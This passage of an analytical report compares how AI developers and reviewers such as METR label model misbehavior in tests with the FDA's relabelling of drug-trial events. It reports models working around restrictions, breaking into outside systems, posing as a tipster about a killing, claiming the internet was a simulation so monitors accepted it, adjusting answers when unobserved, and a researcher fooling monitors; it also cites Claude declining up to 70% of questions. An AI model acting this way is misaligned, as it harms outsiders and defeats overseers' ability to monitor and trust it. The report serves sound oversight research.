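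The category isn't very informative either. The tip fits the second category, but "submitting a sensitive form" would also cover a genuine application sent too early. The tip is worrying because the model posed as somebody with knowledge of a killing. Anthropic described most of the cases in its report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That describes the link-shortening cases well, but there is no such restriction in the published accounts of the tip. The model did roughly what it had been told to do, but nobody should have let it do that on that page.

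Anthropic said it left out the organizations' names partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each government agency involved, briefed the White House, and said it was changing its training. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

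Nobody can yet combine these cases with other companies' cases. Anthropic writes of "unintended" and "unsanctioned" actions, and OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior in September. AI developers have no shared definitions for these words, which puts them roughly where drug companies were before MedDRA.

### What a capability threshold requires

Thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons are the easiest to compare, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have one. The table paraphrases these thresholds from the policies the companies published in 2025.

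| Developer | A model reaches the threshold if it can | Who rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (March 2025) | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them | The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Give novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
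| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, in a set of reference scenarios | Internal governance councils |

The same test results could cross one of these thresholds and not another. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 is strict because a model can cross the threshold without being more helpful than its current rivals. Google DeepMind's definition requires an estimate of how much harm would follow, so two analysts could agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it crosses the threshold. The words "significantly" and "meaningful" also leave a lot of room for interpretation.

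Developers also change their definitions. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels from its policy and stopped tracking persuasion under it. Five months later Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for automating AI research in two. It rewrote its whole policy in February 2026, and now has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel ones.

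Some of these changes are improvements, but each makes it harder to compare rulings from different years. Drug analysts get around this by converting old data to one version of MedDRA. To do the same for an AI model, somebody would have to apply the new definition to the old test results, which outsiders don't have.

Developers can also apply safeguards before deciding whether a result is dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, although it hadn't determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold. Like the FDA's worst-case analysis in 2004, this is the safer choice when the evidence is poor, if the company says openly that the case is unclear.

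### What the law counts as an incident

Lawmakers have written definitions of their own, mostly for much graver events than the ones in Anthropic's reports.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | Death or injury from a loss of control, or from unauthorized access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
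| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Critical harm, or certain events that give evidence of a higher risk of it, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request | 72 hours |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind |

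California's law mentions tests only once, to exempt a model's deception of its developer when it happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out. This is reasonable, since otherwise every successful test for deception would be a reportable incident. The other kinds of incident count wherever they happen, so an injury caused during a test would be included.

The 2026 break-ins happened during tests, but they seem to fall outside SB 53 for other reasons. Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining ground for reporting them would be deception, and Anthropic concluded that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. Under this law, a company's own finding on that point can decide whether it has to report anything.

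The evidence for that finding is fairly good but imperfect. When Anthropic's staff asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might be doing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when they described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. This is a small sign that the model adjusted its answers to its audience, but it falls far short of showing that the model was subverting the company's controls.

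New York's original wording might have covered the Mythos 5 case, because nobody had asked the model to attack outsiders. The developer would still have had to accept the event as evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

The European code is the most likely to apply. It covers a model's whole life cycle, including testing, and lists cyberattacks among cybersecurity breaches. Getting into a security firm's live database could well qualify, but the breach has to be "serious", and the developer first decides whether it is. The code is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

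The false tip seems to fall outside all three. It injured nobody and involved no break-in, so the Philadelphia police heard about it because Anthropic chose to tell them.

### Why developers write their own definitions

Developers defend this arrangement mainly by arguing that the science is too young for fixed rules. Anthropic calls alignment "unsettled science" and considers it an open research problem to build tests that show how a model will behave in ordinary use. A legislature writing a definition in 2024 would hardly have anticipated a model that reasons its way into treating the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic's two categories describe that behavior better than anything in the three laws.

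Speed is another reason for developers to label their own test results. Anthropic attributes the weakness of its July analysis to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, and waiting for an outside panel would have delayed the disclosure. The developer also has the transcripts, the staff who built the tests, and the tools for looking inside the model, which nobody else can use without its permission.

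These are good reasons for a developer to write the first label, but they don't show that the developer should also decide the final one. The July label was assigned quickly and was wrong, and a second look with better methods corrected it. The eight replies to the FDA's 2003 letter could not be compared with one another, which is another reason not to leave the definitions to each company.

Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behavior, with "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". Such criteria would be most useful if the company published them before the next incident, so that outsiders could tell whether it had followed them.

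## Outside review of the labels AI developers give

The nonprofit METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments five times since October 2025. Each time it agreed that the risk was low, though it often thought Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. These reviews are the closest equivalent in AI to the FDA's relabelling of suicidal events, but they examine the developer's overall argument more than its labels for individual cases.

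### Agreement for a different reason

The broadest conclusion METR has reviewed is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for this with eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the skill to do harm unnoticed. Others are that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder misalignment.

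Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough, and not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Good training might also make a stronger model safe, but a conclusion based on limited capabilities stops holding once the models become capable enough.

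The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But Anthropic had chosen those examples, just as the drug companies had written the narratives that the Columbia raters read. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, and METR's conclusions didn't change during the company's check.

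In March 2026, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 but doubted that the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. For that review, METR saw five passages hidden from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Two readings of the same records

The clearest correction of a label came from METR (2026), which found that Anthropic's summary of an internal survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The survey covered how people inside the company used Opus 4.6, and in February 2026 Anthropic relied partly on it to argue that the risk of the model automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. In a drug trial, the equivalent would be counting a patient who never came back as a patient without side effects.

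METR also criticized the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the original report's evidence alone, but agreed with it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

The August report led to a disagreement about a cut-off. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

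METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Anthropic's public wording, "not yet", was fair as a best guess, but it presented an uncertain estimate as a definite no. The estimate of 1.97 was only 1.5% below the threshold of 2, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely.

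METR has also tested the monitors, the software that assigns the first labels. METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thinks a current model would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion depends on models continuing to write down their plans and on monitors rejecting false accounts. Anthropic's monitors accepted a false account when Mythos 5 claimed that the internet was a simulation.

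In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often and got more answers wrong. Which company's models did better depends on whether a refusal counts as a failure. Anthropic judged o3 at least as well aligned as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely to help with simulated misuse.

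Each company knew whose model it was testing and used tests it had developed for its own models. Neither relabeled the other's existing records, so the exercise couldn't show how much a developer's labels differ from a rival's.

### How often graders agree

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, had three experts judge whether each of 300 responses from AI models gave harmful help. The experts agreed about 95% of the time, and their majority verdict was used to evaluate several automatic graders. The counts and kappas below are calculated from the published error rates.

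| Grader | Responses labeled harmful, of 300 | Agreement with the experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' majority | 110 | – | – |
| Search for typical refusal phrases | 222 | 56% | 0.22 |
| HarmBench classifier | 147 | 78% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 126 | 91% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Llama Guard | 60 | 72% | 0.33 |

A developer that used Llama Guard would have reported about half as many harmful responses as the experts found, and one that searched for refusal phrases would have reported twice as many. Newer models are probably better graders. But developers still choose their own graders, and a reader who sees only the final rate can't tell how much that choice affected it.

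People can agree well about more complicated labels once they share definitions. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of AI agents working in teams into 14 types. Their human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 after refining the definitions together, and a language model given those definitions reached 0.77 against the human labels. The annotators' 0.88 is close to the 0.84 that the FDA's auditors reached in 2004 with the Columbia panel's rules, but the annotators had helped write the definitions, and people new to a scheme may agree less.

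The evidence is thinner for public incident databases. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had two people independently classify each incident it coded in the AI Incident Database, followed by a further review. The design is good and would make it easy to calculate a kappa for the two coders' agreement, but the description of the process doesn't include one. The coders also relied largely on news reports, in which a journalist or company had already described what happened. METR rates incidents on its own scale, by how far the agent overreached and how deceptive it was, so its ratings can't simply be combined with anyone else's.

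### The Columbia steps beside current practice

| Columbia's step | Nearest current practice | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Search beyond the events already labeled suicidal | Anthropic used its own model to review 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts | All the transcripts, including those nobody flagged |
| Remove the original label and the company's name | Anthropic had fresh copies of Mythos 5 judge evidence apart from the first run's account of it | Transcripts edited by someone who won't rate them |
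| Train raters on one set of definitions | Each developer instructs its own graders | Written definitions, practice cases and specialist knowledge |
| Settle disagreements by a fixed rule | METR publishes its dissent, and the developer's ruling stands | Authority over the final label |
| Audit a sample of the ratings | METR checks the developer's reasoning and has tested its monitors | A second group with access to the same records |

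A wide search is now possible in principle. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take about 153,000 hours, or more than 75 years for one person working full time, so software has to make the first pass. Outsiders can then check what it missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. If one in 10,000 of those contained a serious case, they would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

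Removing the label is harder than it was in 2004, because deleting the developer's grade would leave the model's own claims in the transcript, such as "this is only a simulation". Raters could record one rating based on the list of actions alone and a second after reading the model's reasoning. The developer's name is also hard to hide, since models mention who made them and each company's tools have recognizable names. If the raters are themselves models, they may favor their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that language models can often recognize text they wrote and tend to score it higher. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is useful for catching mistakes but can't count as an outside opinion.

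Common definitions need less access than any other step, and developers could start on them now. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so one group of raters has already looked at four companies. But Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make standardized claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. The FDA had a similar problem in 2003 and partly solved it by writing stricter instructions, but it could order drug companies to follow them.

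Finding independent raters is also difficult. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, partly because it has too few staff. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Such ties could well soften METR's judgments, although it has published several findings unfavorable to Anthropic. Columbia's raters were in a simpler position because the FDA, not a drug company, had hired them.

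Gyges also objects that METR has authority only for as long as Anthropic grants it, which more access wouldn't change. Anthropic revises its reports in response to METR's comments, and METR published one review of the February report as first received and another that anticipated the changes. But if the two still disagree about a threshold, no procedure settles the dispute. An outsider also can't stop a doubtful label from spreading. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* how the company told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, and later retreated from this claim. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has agreed that the letter could have been handled better.

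OpenAI has moved in the same direction as Anthropic, but less far. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

### No placebo group

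Even an exact copy of the Columbia steps would lack the placebo comparison that made the 2004 result convincing. A developer usually wants to know how often one model misbehaves, and that model has no untreated version to compare it with, because a model without training produces gibberish.

Suppose a grader flags 80% of runs with misbehavior and 0.1% of harmless runs. An older model misbehaves in 100 of a million runs and a newer one in 300.

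| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 100 | 300 |
| Real cases flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total flagged | 1,080 | 1,240 |

A reader who saw only the newer model's total would think it misbehaved four times as often as it did. A reader who saw both models' totals would see a 15% increase when the true rate had tripled. The difference between the totals, 160 cases, is much closer to the true difference of 200. People can reread the flagged runs and discard the false positives, but this won't find the cases the grader missed.

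Testers have some substitutes for a placebo. They can give the same tasks to an earlier model or to a competitor's. The developer can also test a version of the model from before the later stages of its training, though outsiders seldom get that version. Unlike doctors, testers can return to the same moment hundreds of times and change one detail, as Anthropic did when it added clues that the internet was real. These comparisons can show what makes the behavior more or less common, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use, particularly if the model behaves better when a task looks like a test.

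### What the developer knows and can't publish

A developer's staff know things about a test that a transcript doesn't show, such as whether a tool was broken or whether an instruction meant something different to the model than it would to a stranger. Without that knowledge, an outside rater could easily label a software fault as deception. Even outsiders with full access may not find the answer obvious. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about what it showed overall.

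Confidentiality is the stronger argument. A transcript of a model helping with a chemical weapon would give its readers the same help, and a detailed account of how someone fooled a monitor would show others how to do it. Anthropic also says that some information, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged that the redactions were justified on balance.

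By November 2026 Anthropic was redacting more heavily. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a real safety concern, but a company would also want to keep such information from competitors for commercial reasons, so a reader can't tell which motive decided a particular cut. METR was at least allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

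None of these reasons prevents a developer from publishing the results of a relabelling. The Columbia group's comparison of 377 patients shows how many cases the experts moved into and out of each category, and it doesn't identify any child. A similar table for AI tests would give the developer's labels, the outside raters' labels and the number of cases where they differed, without printing any transcript.
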